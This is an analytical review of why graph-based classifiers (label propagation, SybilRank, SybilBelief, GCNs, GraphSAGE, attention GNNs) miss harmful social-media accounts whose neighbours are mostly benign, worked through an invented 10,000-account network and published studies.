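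Bots are commonly said to hide by surrounding themselves with genuine users, which Ye and colleagues call "heterophilous disguise". As evidence, they cite a decline in class homophily over time, from 0.98 in Cresci-15, a dataset from 2015, to 0.11 in TwiBot-20 and 0.21 in MGTAB. The drop after 2015 is large, and bot operators may well have changed their behaviour. However, MGTAB is newer than TwiBot-20 and has the higher value, so the decline is not steady. The teams that built the datasets also selected accounts differently, which could change the measured homophily even if the bots behaved the same way.

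A bot may have human neighbours because it is disguising itself or simply because humans outnumber bots. If bots are disguising themselves, they should become more isolated from one another as detectors improve. If the cause is rarity, isolation will be normal for any rare kind of account that has no particular reason to seek out its own kind.

Bots can favor other bots in one type of tie and humans in another. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) examined billions of follow ties on Twitter and found that accounts with high bot scores mostly followed, and were mostly followed by, other such accounts. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) examined retweets about "Pizzagate", a false conspiracy theory about a restaurant in Washington, and found that both bots and humans preferred to retweet humans over bots.

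These studies examined different accounts and labelled them in different ways, so the type of tie may not be the only cause of the contrast. But the contrast makes sense, because a follow raises an account's follower count even if it comes from another bot, while a bot meant to spread a human's message has to retweet that human. Both results are several years old and concern Twitter before it became X.

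### Accounts run by language models

Language models can now run accounts that hold conversations, which may affect how many genuine users accept them as contacts. In an experiment reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants could choose whom to follow, and one option was a benign bot, run by a language model, that steered people towards accurate beliefs. Of the participants offered the bot, 70.2% followed it at least once, and 54.4% of these followed it in all three rounds. About 38% of those offered the bot therefore kept the tie throughout, and suspecting that the account was artificial did not seem to deter them.

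People accepted the bot much more readily than Renren users accepted Sybils, whose friend requests succeeded 26% of the time. But the two situations are hardly comparable, because the bot was one of a few sources that might help with a task, while the requests on Renren came from strangers. At most, the experiment suggests that an account run by a language model can gain human neighbours by being useful to them.

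*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined the opposite case, a platform called Chirper where every account is run by a language model. About 43% of follow ties were mutual, which is similar to the level in human networks. Language models evidently form a normal-looking network when they can only follow one another, but this does not show whether they would choose to follow one another among millions of people. Neither study measured the ties of harmful accounts run by language models on a platform with real users, which are the ties a detector would have to use.

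### Harm that seeks company and harm that needs victims

Twitter and Renren may differ because hateful users look for agreement, while scammers need victims. The same reasoning applies to an advertiser's fake account, which gains nothing by showing its advertisements to other fakes, and to a groomer, who has to reach a child. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan similarly argue that fake accounts connect mainly to real ones to maximise their influence.

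If this is right, local homophily should be high for hateful users and low for accounts that need victims. The two largest sources of evidence agree with this prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that hateful users, unlike spammers, used fewer links and hashtags per tweet than normal users, which fits the idea that they wanted something other than reach. Bots are a poor test of the explanation because "bot" describes how an account operates, not what its operator wants.

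The main weakness of this comparison is that the two sets of figures differ in both the type of harm and the type of tie. The Twitter figures concern hateful users and retweets, while the Renren figures concern advertising and friendships. A retweet usually expresses agreement, whereas a friendship on Renren helped an account reach someone. Perhaps hateful users would have looked as isolated from one another as Sybils if the ties had been friendships, since many of their friends would have been relatives and old classmates. Sybils might have looked clustered in a retweet network if their operator had used them to promote one another's posts.

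It may therefore be more accurate to apply the distinction to ties instead of accounts. Ties that express approval would tend to join harmful accounts to one another, and ties that give access would tend to join them to their targets. The results on bots support this, since bots clustered in follows but not in retweets. Which accounts a tie joins also depends on what the tie does for the account that makes it, and not on the kind of tie alone, since retweets joined hateful users to one another but joined the Pizzagate bots to humans.

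Accounts that need victims may also have accomplices. A groomer must have contact with at least one child, but the groomer's other contacts could be accomplices. An account with one victim and 19 accomplices would have a local homophily of 0.95. Harassment often involves many people attacking one target, and these people may well follow each other. The need for victims therefore implies only that such accounts have some benign neighbours. Showing that most of their neighbours are benign requires counting them.

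The Renren study counted connections between harmful accounts, but mainly accounts that spread advertising spam. Applying its result to grooming, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), harassment or fraud is an inference from what these harms require. The inference is stronger for a scammer who works alone and contacts strangers, much as a Renren Sybil does, than for an abuser who belongs to a community of abusers. Court records could help to test it, but prosecutors have to identify victims and may have no reason to list everyone else the defendant followed, so a count based on these records could make an offender look more isolated than they were.

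Fake accounts that all aim to pass as genuine can still connect in different ways. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe some that form dense clusters to strengthen their presence and others that refuse connections with other fakes to look authentic. An account's purpose is therefore a reason to expect a certain pattern of ties, but researchers still need to measure the actual ties.

A platform that labels both hateful users and spammers "harmful" may create a split class like the one in the invented 10,000-account network, where the average does not reveal the isolated accounts.

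## How classifiers use neighbours and lose the isolated account

Almost every neighbourhood-based classifier averages over an account's neighbours at some point. This can make the classifier miss isolated accounts, just as a class average can make a researcher miss them.

The invented 10,000-account network makes the effect easy to calculate. Each harmful account has ten harmful and ten benign neighbours in the clustered version, and 20 benign neighbours in the scattered version. If we assume for simplicity that no benign account has more than one harmful neighbour, the clustered version has 1,000 benign accounts with a harmful neighbour ("contacts") and the scattered version has 2,000. The other benign accounts are "ordinary".

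### Votes and label propagation

The simplest method is a vote among neighbours with known labels:

score(u) = harmful neighbours of u / all neighbours of u

In the clustered network, harmful accounts score 10/20, their contacts 1/20 and ordinary accounts 0/20, so a cut-off of 0.25 separates the classes perfectly. In the scattered network, harmful accounts score 0/20 and their contacts 1/20, so the contacts look more suspicious than the harmful accounts. The AUC is about 40%, worse than guessing. Reversing the rule to flag accounts with no harmful neighbour hardly helps, because only 100 of those 8,000 accounts are harmful, or 1.25% compared with 1% in the whole network.

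A vote needs labels for the neighbours, and platforms have few labels. Label propagation fills the gaps. Labelled accounts keep a fixed score, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, and every other account repeatedly takes the average score of its neighbours:

score(u) ← Σ score(v) / d(u)

The sum covers the neighbours v of account u, and d(u) is their number. The final scores minimise the total squared difference between neighbours' scores. Kipf and Welling (2016) point out in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* that such methods assume connected nodes are likely to share a label. Calling an isolated account harmful creates a difference on each of its 20 ties that calling it benign would avoid.

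If moderators have labelled a random half of each class, the unlabelled harmful accounts in the clustered network have an average score of about 0.34, far above any benign group. In the scattered network, their average is about 0.002, compared with 0.005 for unlabelled ordinary accounts and 0.055 for unlabelled contacts of known harmful accounts. They therefore look safer than the typical unlabelled benign account. These figures are rough and assume random ties between benign accounts.

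SybilWalk, the detector in *Random Walk based Fake Account Detection*, uses nearly the same rule. It considers a random walk that starts at an account and follows a randomly chosen tie at each step. The account's score is the probability that the walk reaches the label "Sybil" before "benign". From an isolated account, the first step always leads to a benign neighbour.

### Trust that spreads from genuine accounts

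Other Sybil detectors start their walks from accounts known to be genuine. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe SybilRank, which divides a fixed amount of trust among a few accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its neighbours in equal shares:

T(v) ← Σ T(u) / d(u)

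The sum covers the neighbours u of account v. If the rounds continued indefinitely, an account's trust would depend only on its number of ties. SybilRank therefore stops after a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of ties, and human reviewers start with the accounts that have the lowest trust per tie.

Homophily affects the result through the number of "attack edges", ties between fake and genuine accounts. If there are few, little trust reaches the fakes before the process stops. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018) state in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* that assuming few attack edges is equivalent to assuming homophily. But the invented network shows that moderate homophily may not be enough. Suppose trust starts evenly spread over all benign accounts.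 In the clustered version, the harmful accounts have about 15% less trust than ordinary ones after three rounds, but well under 1% less after ten, because half of their ties are attack edges. In the scattered version, the difference has also practically disappeared by then. If 19 of each harmful account's 20 ties led to other harmful accounts, they would still have about 60% less trust after ten rounds.

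Cao and colleagues prove that when attack edges are placed at random in a well-connected network, the number of fakes that rank above genuine users is at most of the order of g log n, where g is the number of attack edges and n is the number of accounts. In the scattered network, g is 2,000 and log n is about 9, so the limit is around 18,000, ignoring a constant factor. This offers no protection because there are only 100 fakes.

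SybilRank worked well on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. The 90% figure measures precision, so it leaves out fakes elsewhere in the ranking, where most fakes with many genuine friends would be. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SybilRank may rank such fakes as trustworthy, and that all defences based on the social graph share this weakness. They designed SybilRank to find fakes made cheaply and in bulk.

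SybilRank did worse than random selection would have on a Twitter network of about 42 million accounts. Wang and colleagues counted suspended accounts as Sybils. These made up about 0.56% of the labelled accounts but only 0.33% of the 10,000 accounts SybilRank ranked as most suspicious. Twitter users can follow an account without its acceptance, which may explain much of the contrast with Tuenti.

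Wang and colleagues suggest first removing the obvious fakes with a feature-only classifier, so that fewer attack edges remain. They also attribute the scattered Sybils on Renren to its lack of such filters. That explanation is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues report that Renren already used several detection techniques, which caught most of the banned accounts. Filtering first may still be good practice, but it leaves the isolated fakes to the feature-only classifier.

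### Multiplying the evidence

*SybilBelief* (2013) replaces the average with a calculation of probabilities, known as belief propagation. Wang and colleagues give a simplified version. Let p(v) be the current probability that neighbour v is a Sybil, and let w be the probability that two connected accounts have the same label. The evidence from v alone gives account u the probability

f(v) = w × p(v) + (1 − w) × (1 − p(v))

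The rule then combines all the neighbours with a starting probability q:

p(u) = q × Π f(v) / (q × Π f(v) + (1 − q) × Π (1 − f(v)))

Homophily enters through w. Suppose w is 0.6, a weak assumption, and q is 0.5. Each neighbour known to be benign then multiplies the odds that u is benign by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Twenty of them multiply the odds by about 3,325. A contact has 19 benign neighbours and one harmful one, so its odds are multiplied by only about 1,478.

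In the scattered network, having only benign neighbours slightly raises an account's probability of being harmful, from 1% to 1.25%. The rule is so far off because it uses the same w for both classes. In this network, 99% of a benign account's neighbours share its label, but none of a harmful account's neighbours do. No single w fits both classes, and fitting one to the whole network gives a high value because 98% of ties join benign accounts.

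The starting probability can come from a feature-only classifier, which would give an isolated account a way to stand out. But with these numbers, the classifier would have to put the odds that the account is harmful above 3,325 to 1 to outweigh the neighbours. (Wang and colleagues went on to replace the product with a sum, which is faster and easier to keep stable. In one version, an account's score is its starting score plus the average score of its neighbours.)

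A more flexible approach gives each tie its own weight. *Íntegro* (2015) addresses the problem that fakes can befriend many real users, which breaks the assumption of few attack edges. It predicts which real users are likely to have accepted a fake as a friend, then lowers the weights of all their ties so that less trust passes through them. This also weakens many good ties. In the scattered network, the 2,000 contacts have 2,000 tie ends leading to harmful accounts and 38,000 to benign ones.

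Wang, Jia and Gong (2018), in *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification with Joint Weight Learning*, tested this weighting on Twitter, assuming a predictor that identified every such user. The AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.57 for a similar method that gave every tie the same weight.

Their own method alternates between updating the scores and learning the weights. It adjusts the weights to give labelled accounts the right scores, and also to give more weight to ties between accounts that currently have similar scores. Compared with giving every tie the same weight, this raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73 on Twitter and from 0.68 to 0.77 on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo.

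The improvement is substantial, but the second adjustment probably makes an unlabelled isolated account harder to detect. Its benign neighbours give it a benign score in the first round. Because that score matches its neighbours' scores, the method then strengthens the ties that caused the error. If moderators have already labelled the account, the first adjustment works in the opposite direction, but the classifier is no longer needed to find it.

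Furutani, Shibahara and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering*, show that SybilRank, SybilWalk, SybilBelief and two other detectors all act as low-pass filters. A low-pass filter for sound keeps slow vibrations and removes fast ones. On a network, it keeps gradual changes in score between neighbouring accounts and removes sharp ones. Furutani and colleagues treat the sharp changes as noise, which is reasonable if most of them come from wrong labels or accidental ties. But a harmful account surrounded by benign ones also produces a sharp change, so the filter removes that too.

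### Averaging features in a graph neural network

The methods described so far spread labels or scores. A GNN spreads features instead, and learns from labelled accounts how to use them. Each account u starts with its own list of features, h(u). Each layer of the GNN replaces this list with a new one that combines the account's features with those of its neighbours, so two layers bring in information from two steps away.

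The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling uses this rule:

h(u) ← σ( W × Σ h(v) / √((d(u) + 1)(d(v) + 1)) )

The sum covers u and its neighbours. W is a table of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. If every account has 20 ties, the square root is always 21, and the sum is the plain average of 21 accounts.

Kipf and Welling left out the explicit penalty for differences between neighbours because ties may carry information other than similarity. Their rule still favours homophily because it applies the same weight matrix W to an account's own features and to those of its neighbours. Once these are summed, the model cannot separate them.

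This works very well for many tasks. Kipf and Welling tested the GCN on networks of scientific papers, with citations as ties and only 20 labelled papers per subject. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, so the average over linked papers indicates the subject more clearly than one paper's words do. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN was about 80% accurate, while a two-layer network that ignored the ties was 56% accurate.

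GraphSAGE, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, keeps the account's own features separate:

h(u) ← σ( W × [h(u), average of h(v) over the neighbours] )

The square brackets mean that the model places the two lists side by side, so W can apply different weights to each. Hamilton and colleagues found that this led to significant gains. *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) writes the same idea with two tables of weights, one for the account and one for its neighbours. However, detectors called GraphSAGE may use different rules. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) uses the name for a version that averages the account together with its neighbours, much as a GCN does.

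*Graph Attention Networks* (2017) lets the neighbours count unequally:

h(u) ← σ( Σ a(u,v) × W × h(v) )

The model calculates each coefficient a(u,v) from the features of the two accounts. *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) explains that the coefficients lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across an account's neighbours, usually including the account itself. Attention therefore still computes an average, weighted by these coefficients.

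### What one round of averaging does

Suppose each account has a single feature, perhaps a score for how aggressive its posts are. The feature has a mean of 0 for benign accounts and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. A feature-only classifier with a cut-off of 1.5 finds 93% of the harmful accounts. It also flags 6.7% of the benign ones, which is about 660 accounts, so most of the accounts it flags are benign.

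A GCN averages the feature over each account and its 20 neighbours, which reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√21, or about 0.22. In the clustered network, 11 of the 21 accounts in a harmful account's average are harmful, so the average has a mean of 33/21, or 1.57. The mean for ordinary accounts is 0. With a cut-off halfway between the two means, at 0.79, the classifier finds practically all of the harmful accounts and flags only about three benign ones.

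The only 3 in an isolated harmful account's average is its own, so its mean is 3/21, or 0.14. A benign account with one harmful neighbour has the same mean, since its average also covers one harmful account and 20 benign ones. The two averages also have the same distribution, so no cut-off can separate the accounts, and there are 20 such benign accounts for every isolated harmful one.

| | Own feature, cut-off 1.5 | Own feature, cut-off 3.6 | Averaged feature, cut-off 0.79 |
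|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered harmful accounts found | 93% | 27% | 99.98% |
| Isolated harmful accounts found | 93% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary accounts flagged | 6.7% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Contacts flagged | 6.7% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because the feature-only classifier is as strict with ordinary accounts there as the GCN is. At that level, the feature alone finds only about a quarter of the harmful accounts. Averaging over neighbours greatly improves detection when harmful accounts cluster, which is why researchers adopted it, but it misses almost all the isolated ones.

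*Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Mishra, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result in real data. Mishra and colleagues classified about 16,000 tweets as racist, sexist or clean, using a GCN on a graph that linked authors to one another and to their tweets. All 1,939 racist tweets came from five authors, who had also posted sexist or clean tweets. A classifier that used only the text found 70.6% of the racist tweets, while the GCN found 65.0%. Mishra and colleagues attribute the GCN's lower figure to the authors' other tweets, which "eclipsed" the racist ones. When they gave a text classifier both the tweet and a profile of its author from the GCN, it found 79.9%. The GCN did the same kind of averaging here, although it hid tweets among their author's other tweets rather than accounts among their friends.

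### A second round

Most GNNs have at least two layers, so they average more than once. After the first round, the isolated account's feature makes up 1/21 of its own average and 1/21 of the average of each of its 20 neighbours. The second round averages these 21 averages, so the feature's share is 21/441, which is still 1/21, and the account's mean stays at 0.14.

A contact has no such advantage. Its harmful neighbour contributes only 2/441 to its mean, because a two-step path can reach that neighbour in two ways, by pausing and then moving or by moving and then pausing. Even with other harmful accounts two steps away, a contact's mean is only about 0.04, so the harmful account is again distinguishable from its contacts.

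After two rounds, though, the separation is weaker. The standard deviation is about 0.07 if few of an account's neighbours are connected to one another. This puts the isolated account 2.1 standard deviations from an account with no harmful accounts within two steps, compared with 3 for the original feature. In the scattered network, a typical ordinary account has about four harmful accounts exactly two steps away, which reduces the separation to about 1.7. A clustered harmful account is about 12 standard deviations from an ordinary one, so a model trained mainly on clustered accounts can fit its training data with a cut-off too high to catch the isolated ones.

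### What learned weights and attention can repair

Training cannot undo the first average in a GCN with one feature, because a larger weight in W multiplies the isolated account's 0.14 and the random variation by the same amount. Replacing the average with a sum does not help in this example, since every account has 20 ties and the sum is therefore always 21 times the average.

A sum can help if the number of connected accounts matters. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses one in a detector at the payment service Alipay. The detector's graph links accounts to the phones, SIM cards and other devices they use. An attacker can afford only so many devices, so malicious accounts tend to share a few. An earlier method at Alipay scored an account by the size of its group, and it performed much worse on malicious accounts in small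 groups. Liu and colleagues trained a GNN partly to deal with this. The GNN still relies on malicious accounts sharing devices, so if an attacker uses a single account on a single phone, the sum has no other malicious accounts to include.

Additional features can help a GNN detect an isolated scammer. If the scammer's victims all receive an unusual number of messages from strangers, the average of that feature around the scammer is also unusual. A GNN can learn to treat that average as a sign of harm, even though every neighbour is benign. This depends on the scammer's contacts differing from other people's contacts, which they do not in the one-feature example.

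GraphSAGE can keep the account's own feature intact, but it still has to learn to use it. In the clustered network, a harmful account has a mean of 3 on its own feature and 1.5 on its neighbours' average. The neighbours' average is much less noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The best linear rule for separating the classes is therefore

own feature + 10 × neighbours' average

Harmful accounts in the clustered network have a mean of 18 on this scale, and ordinary accounts have a mean of 0. With a cut-off of 9, the rule finds 99.99% of the clustered harmful accounts. Isolated harmful accounts have a mean of 3, and the rule finds 0.7% of them. If its neighbours average 0, an account needs a feature value of 9 to be flagged, three times the mean for harmful accounts. The model still has the information needed to find most isolated accounts, but training on clustered accounts gave that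 information little weight. Training on the scattered network would reduce the weight on the neighbours to about zero, and recall would return to 93% and false positives to their earlier level.

Attention could in principle solve the problem by giving nearly all the weight to the account itself. A model might learn to do this from clustered accounts, because each has ten benign neighbours that are best ignored. If it learned to favour similar neighbours, it would rely on an isolated account's own feature, because none of that account's neighbours are similar.

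But attention that keeps an isolated harmful account's feature from being averaged with its neighbours' would do the same for a benign account with a high feature. About 660 benign accounts have a feature above 1.5, and averaging with their ordinary neighbours had removed nearly all of them from the list of suspects. Attention also cannot directly use the contrast between an account and its neighbours, because its coefficients are never negative, whereas GraphSAGE can subtract the neighbours' average from the account's own feature.

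### Why training on the majority misleads

*Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a general theory of networks whose accounts differ in their surroundings. The theory starts from a standard random graph with two classes of node. Each node has random features around its class mean, μ₁ or μ₂, and the two means are a distance ρ apart. A node connects to each member of its own class with probability p and to each member of the other class with probability q.

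The standard version uses the same p and q for everyone. Mao and colleagues divide each class into a homophilic group, with p greater than q, and a heterophilic group, with p less than q. The groups differ only in whom they connect to. Their features come from the same distribution, and p + q is the same for both, so they have equally many ties on average.

Averaging over the neighbours, without the node itself, gives a node in class 1 the expected value

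(p × μ₁ + q × μ₂) / (p + q)

The expected local homophily is h = p / (p + q). Averaging changes the distance between the two groups' means from zero to |h₁ − h₂| × ρ, so it splits a class that was uniform before.

Take the feature means from before, 0 for benign and 3 for harmful. Suppose that 90% of a homophilic account's neighbours share its label, but only 10% of a heterophilic account's neighbours do. The averages are then:

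| | Homophilic | Heterophilic |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.3 |

If all accounts were heterophilic, a classifier would learn that an average near 0.3 indicates a harmful account, and would do as well as in a homophilic network. Mao and colleagues stress that GNNs can handle this regular kind of heterophily. The difficulty arises when a network mixes homophilic and heterophilic accounts. If the classes are equally large and 90% of accounts are homophilic, then 90% of the accounts with an average near 0.3 are benign. A classifier that sees only the average does best by calling them all benign, but it then misclassifies every heterophilic harmful account. Training on more accounts from the same mixture would only lead to the same rule.

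Mao and colleagues turn this into two formal results. One concerns two nodes, u and v, that have the same average but different local homophily. The probabilities that they belong to class 1 differ by at most

ρ² / (√(2π) × σ) × |h(u) − h(v)|

where σ measures the spread of the averages. Nodes with the same average and similar homophily therefore probably share a label. Mao and colleagues also draw the converse, that a large difference in homophily makes different labels likely, but an upper limit cannot establish that. The limit is also loose. With a ρ of 3 and 20 neighbours, it exceeds 1 as soon as the two homophily values differ by about 0.06, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

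The main theorem concerns a model that averages over neighbours once and passes the result to an ordinary neural network. For a group m of test nodes, it has roughly this form:

error on group m ≤ training error + O( Kρ / (√(2π) × σ) × (ε + |h(train) − h(m)| × ρ) + other terms )

The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors, and K is the number of classes. ε is the largest distance, in averaged features, between a node in the group and the nearest training node. The last term in the bracket is the difference in homophily between the training nodes and the group. Unlike the other terms, it does not shrink as the training set grows. Training nodes chosen at random mostly follow the majority pattern, so the difference is small for the majority and large for the minority.

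This too is an upper limit on error. It explains how a classifier could do worse on a minority, but the actual error may be well below the limit, so the theory needs support from Mao and colleagues' experiments on real networks.

The theory must be applied to harmful accounts with care, because its model includes benign nodes surrounded by the other class, and hardly any benign account has mostly harmful neighbours on a platform where harm is rare. Most accounts in a network may also have neighbours mostly of their own class even when most harmful accounts do not, as was the case with Renren's banned Sybils. A detector's ability to find harmful accounts depends on the surroundings of the harmful accounts in its training set. The selection of hateful Twitter users for labelling favoured users near others who used hateful terms, which probably made detectors trained on that sample more likely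 to miss isolated hateful users.

The theory also covers only one of the two ways in which classifiers miss isolated accounts in the invented network. If a GCN trains on the scattered network, the harmful accounts in training and test are equally isolated, so there is no difference in homophily between them. The GCN still does poorly because averaging has diluted each account's own feature. More labelled examples of isolated accounts would not restore that feature, though they would help the GraphSAGE rule, which keeps the feature but has learned to give it too little weight.

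How much they would help depends on how rare the isolated accounts are. In the split version of the network, 50 harmful accounts are isolated among 9,900 benign ones. A model that keeps the account's own feature and makes as few errors as possible would flag an account with only benign neighbours if its feature was above about 3.3, because below that level the account is more likely to be benign. It would find about 40% of the isolated accounts. Finding more would require accepting more false positives or having better information about each account.

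## Tests on accounts with benign neighbours

The invented network shows how averaging can hide an isolated account, but not how often this happens on real platforms. To find out, researchers would need a detector's recall on harmful accounts with mostly benign neighbours, which few studies report. The nearest substitutes are an error analysis of hateful users on Gab and Twitter, and a breakdown of results by local homophily in networks unrelated to abuse.

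### Hateful users on Gab and Twitter

Das and colleagues trained their classifiers on between 5% and 80% of the labelled users and always tested them on a separate 20%. The best text classifier used doc2vec, which turns all of a user's posts into a list of 100 numbers. The GNNs received the same 100 numbers as features, so any advantage over the text classifier came from the ties. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful users and the F1 for everyone else.

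| | Gab, 5% of labels | Gab, 80% | Twitter, 5% | Twitter, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (doc2vec) | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.758 |
| Ties only (DeepWalk) | 0.652 | 0.734 | 0.757 | 0.779 |
| Text and ties (GCN) | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Text and ties (GraphSAGE) | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.762 | 0.777 |
| Text and ties (attention GNN) | 0.791 | 0.833 | 0.780 | 0.787 |

The attention GNN did best in all four columns. With 5% of the labels (about 40 users on Gab), it did better than the text classifier did with 80%.

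The GCN's result on Gab looks like dilution. It scored below the text classifier at every amount of training data, while GraphSAGE, which keeps a user's own features separate, scored well above it. The pattern isn't entirely consistent, though, since a second attention model, the graph attention network, also scored below the text classifier on Gab.

These results date from 2021, and the text classifiers were weak by current standards. The only one based on a pretrained language model, BERT, read just the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each user's posts. A current model could read all the posts, which might reduce the advantage of using ties.

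On Twitter, classifiers that used only ties did better than those that used only text. This may be partly because Ribeiro and colleagues used a score to choose which users to label, and that score spread along the same retweets that the classifiers later used.

Das and colleagues chose their Gab users in a similar way. They began with 2,769 users who had each written at least ten posts containing a term from a list of 45, spread a score from these users along reposts for five rounds, and sorted everyone into three tiers by score. They then drew 300 users from each tier and kept those on whose label the annotators agreed:

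| Tier | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57 | 217 |
| Medium | 108 | 129 |
| High | 258 | 29 |

Hateful users with few hateful contacts would mostly be in the low tier, which supplied only 57 of the 423 hateful users (13%). The low tier's real share of Gab's hateful users could be much larger. For example, if 90% of Gab's users were in the low tier and 5% in each of the others, then at the rates in the table, nearly three quarters of all hateful users would be in the low tier.

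The tiers also make the task easier for a detector that uses ties. A rule that classifies every user in the high tier as hateful and everyone else as benign has a macro F1 of 0.75, slightly above the text classifier with 5% of the labels. The network doesn't explain all of this result, because the tier partly reflects a user's own words. Still, a sample chosen this way probably overstates how much ties would help with a random sample of Gab's users.

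### The error analysis

In the error analysis, the explanation tool picked out ten accounts for each case. On average, seven of the ten were hateful when only the GNN was right, and six were not hateful when only the text classifier was right.

Where only the GNN was right, about 2% of a user's own posts contained a word from a list of hate terms, compared with 5% where the text classifier typically succeeded. The words that most influenced the text classifier when it failed included "fam" and "girlfriend", which have no obvious connection to hate. So the GNN helped with users whose language was mild but who were close to other hateful users. Das and colleagues conclude that GNNs will be less useful for finding isolated hateful users.

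That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The samples were small, and Das and colleagues don't report how often each kind of disagreement occurred, so we can't tell what share of the GNN's misses involved mostly benign neighbours.

The explanation tool searches for the accounts that best explain the GNN's answer, so when the answer is "not hateful", it will tend to pick benign accounts even from a mixed neighbourhood. This may cause some of the difference between seven hateful accounts and four. Counting all the neighbours would avoid the problem. The GNN also has two layers, so some of the ten accounts may be two steps away rather than direct neighbours.

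Four hateful accounts in ten is also a high proportion for Twitter, where only 11% of the labelled users were hateful. If the GNN fails even in neighbourhoods this mixed, it might do worse with users who have no hateful neighbours, but the error analysis did not test that.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that their model can fail when a hateful user has mostly non-hateful neighbours, or a non-hateful user has mostly hateful ones. They add that ties don't help detect a hateful user who has few connections to other hateful users, and they leave such cases to future work.

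### Swapping the text

In a second experiment, on Gab only, Das and colleagues measured how much the attention GNN relied on a user's neighbours. They replaced the text features of each hateful user in the test set with the average text features of the non-hateful users, leaving the ties unchanged. The GNN retained 51% of its correct "hateful" classifications. When they gave non-hateful users the average text features of hateful ones, it retained only 7% of its correct "not hateful" classifications.

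Das and colleagues take this as evidence that hateful users have distinctive neighbourhoods, and the 51% figure supports them. The GNN could identify about half of the hateful users it had caught without any hateful content in their own text. An isolated user whose posts look harmless would not be detectable through their neighbourhood either.

A non-hateful user with hateful text is roughly an artificial isolated account, since it combines hateful posts with a benign user's neighbours. If 7% of the GNN's predictions stayed the same, it classified the other 93% of these users as hateful, so benign neighbours did not stop it from reacting to hateful text, at least on Gab.

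This is some of the best evidence against the view that GNNs always miss isolated accounts, though it has several weaknesses. Average hateful text is a fairly clear signal, and many real hateful users write less recognisably. Non-hateful users on Gab may follow many hateful ones, so their neighbourhoods may not be very benign. The model may also have favoured the label "hateful" in general, because 53% of the labelled users were hateful. In both swaps, the text and the neighbours suggested opposite labels, and the model chose "hateful" more often than not.

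The results of the swap and the error analysis are compatible. A GNN can catch an isolated user whose posts are plainly hateful and still miss one whose posts are ambiguous, because the neighbours then determine the classification.

### Accuracy by local homophily

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of local homophily directly. They used two citation networks, in which most papers cite papers on the same subject, and two networks of linked Wikipedia pages, in which most links join pages with different labels. They sorted the test nodes into bands by local homophily (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and compared a GCN with two feature-only classifiers in each band.

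One of the two models was an ordinary neural network. The other, GLNN, was trained to reproduce a GCN's answers from a node's own features. GLNN makes the comparison fairer because it is about as accurate as a GNN overall but classifies a node without using its neighbours. An ordinary network can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate than a GCN overall, which might hide any advantage it has in a particular band.

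In the citation networks, both feature-only classifiers did better than the GCN on papers with a local homophily below 0.4, and the GCN did better on homophilic papers. In the Wikipedia networks, the GCN tended to do better on heterophilic pages, while the feature-only classifiers often did better on homophilic ones. In one Wikipedia network, however, the ordinary neural network did worse than the GCN in every homophily band, apparently because pages with different labels had similar features. The GCN therefore did badly on nodes whose surroundings were unusual for their network, as the theory predicts, and not because of low homophily in itself.

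In a more severe test, the models were trained only on nodes with the majority pattern and tested only on nodes with the minority pattern. On PubMed, the smaller citation network, the GCN's accuracy was 89.2% with a random split and 51.0% with this one. The ordinary neural network, which was trained on the same papers but did not use citations, was 68.4% accurate on the minority papers, so using the citations lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

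The result was different on the larger citation network. The GCN's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 34.9%, but the ordinary neural network reached only 33.2%, so ignoring the ties did not help. Perhaps papers that mostly cite other subjects are also hard to classify from their own text, because they lie between subjects. A large drop in a GNN's accuracy on low-homophily nodes therefore does not prove that the neighbours caused it. Comparing the GNN with a feature-only classifier on the same nodes distinguishes the two explanations.

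Mao and colleagues also checked their theorem by scoring each test node on its distance from the training nodes in averaged features and local homophily, then dividing the test nodes into five equal groups by score. Accuracy clearly fell as the score rose for five different GNNs. When they sorted by the homophily difference alone, accuracy showed no clear trend across the three groups closest to the training data. The effect of homophily seems concentrated among the nodes that differ most from the training data, which would include an isolated harmful account if the training examples were clustered.

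### What carries over to harmful accounts

The mechanism should also apply to accounts, because a GCN averages features in the same way whether the nodes are papers or accounts, but the size of the effect may differ.

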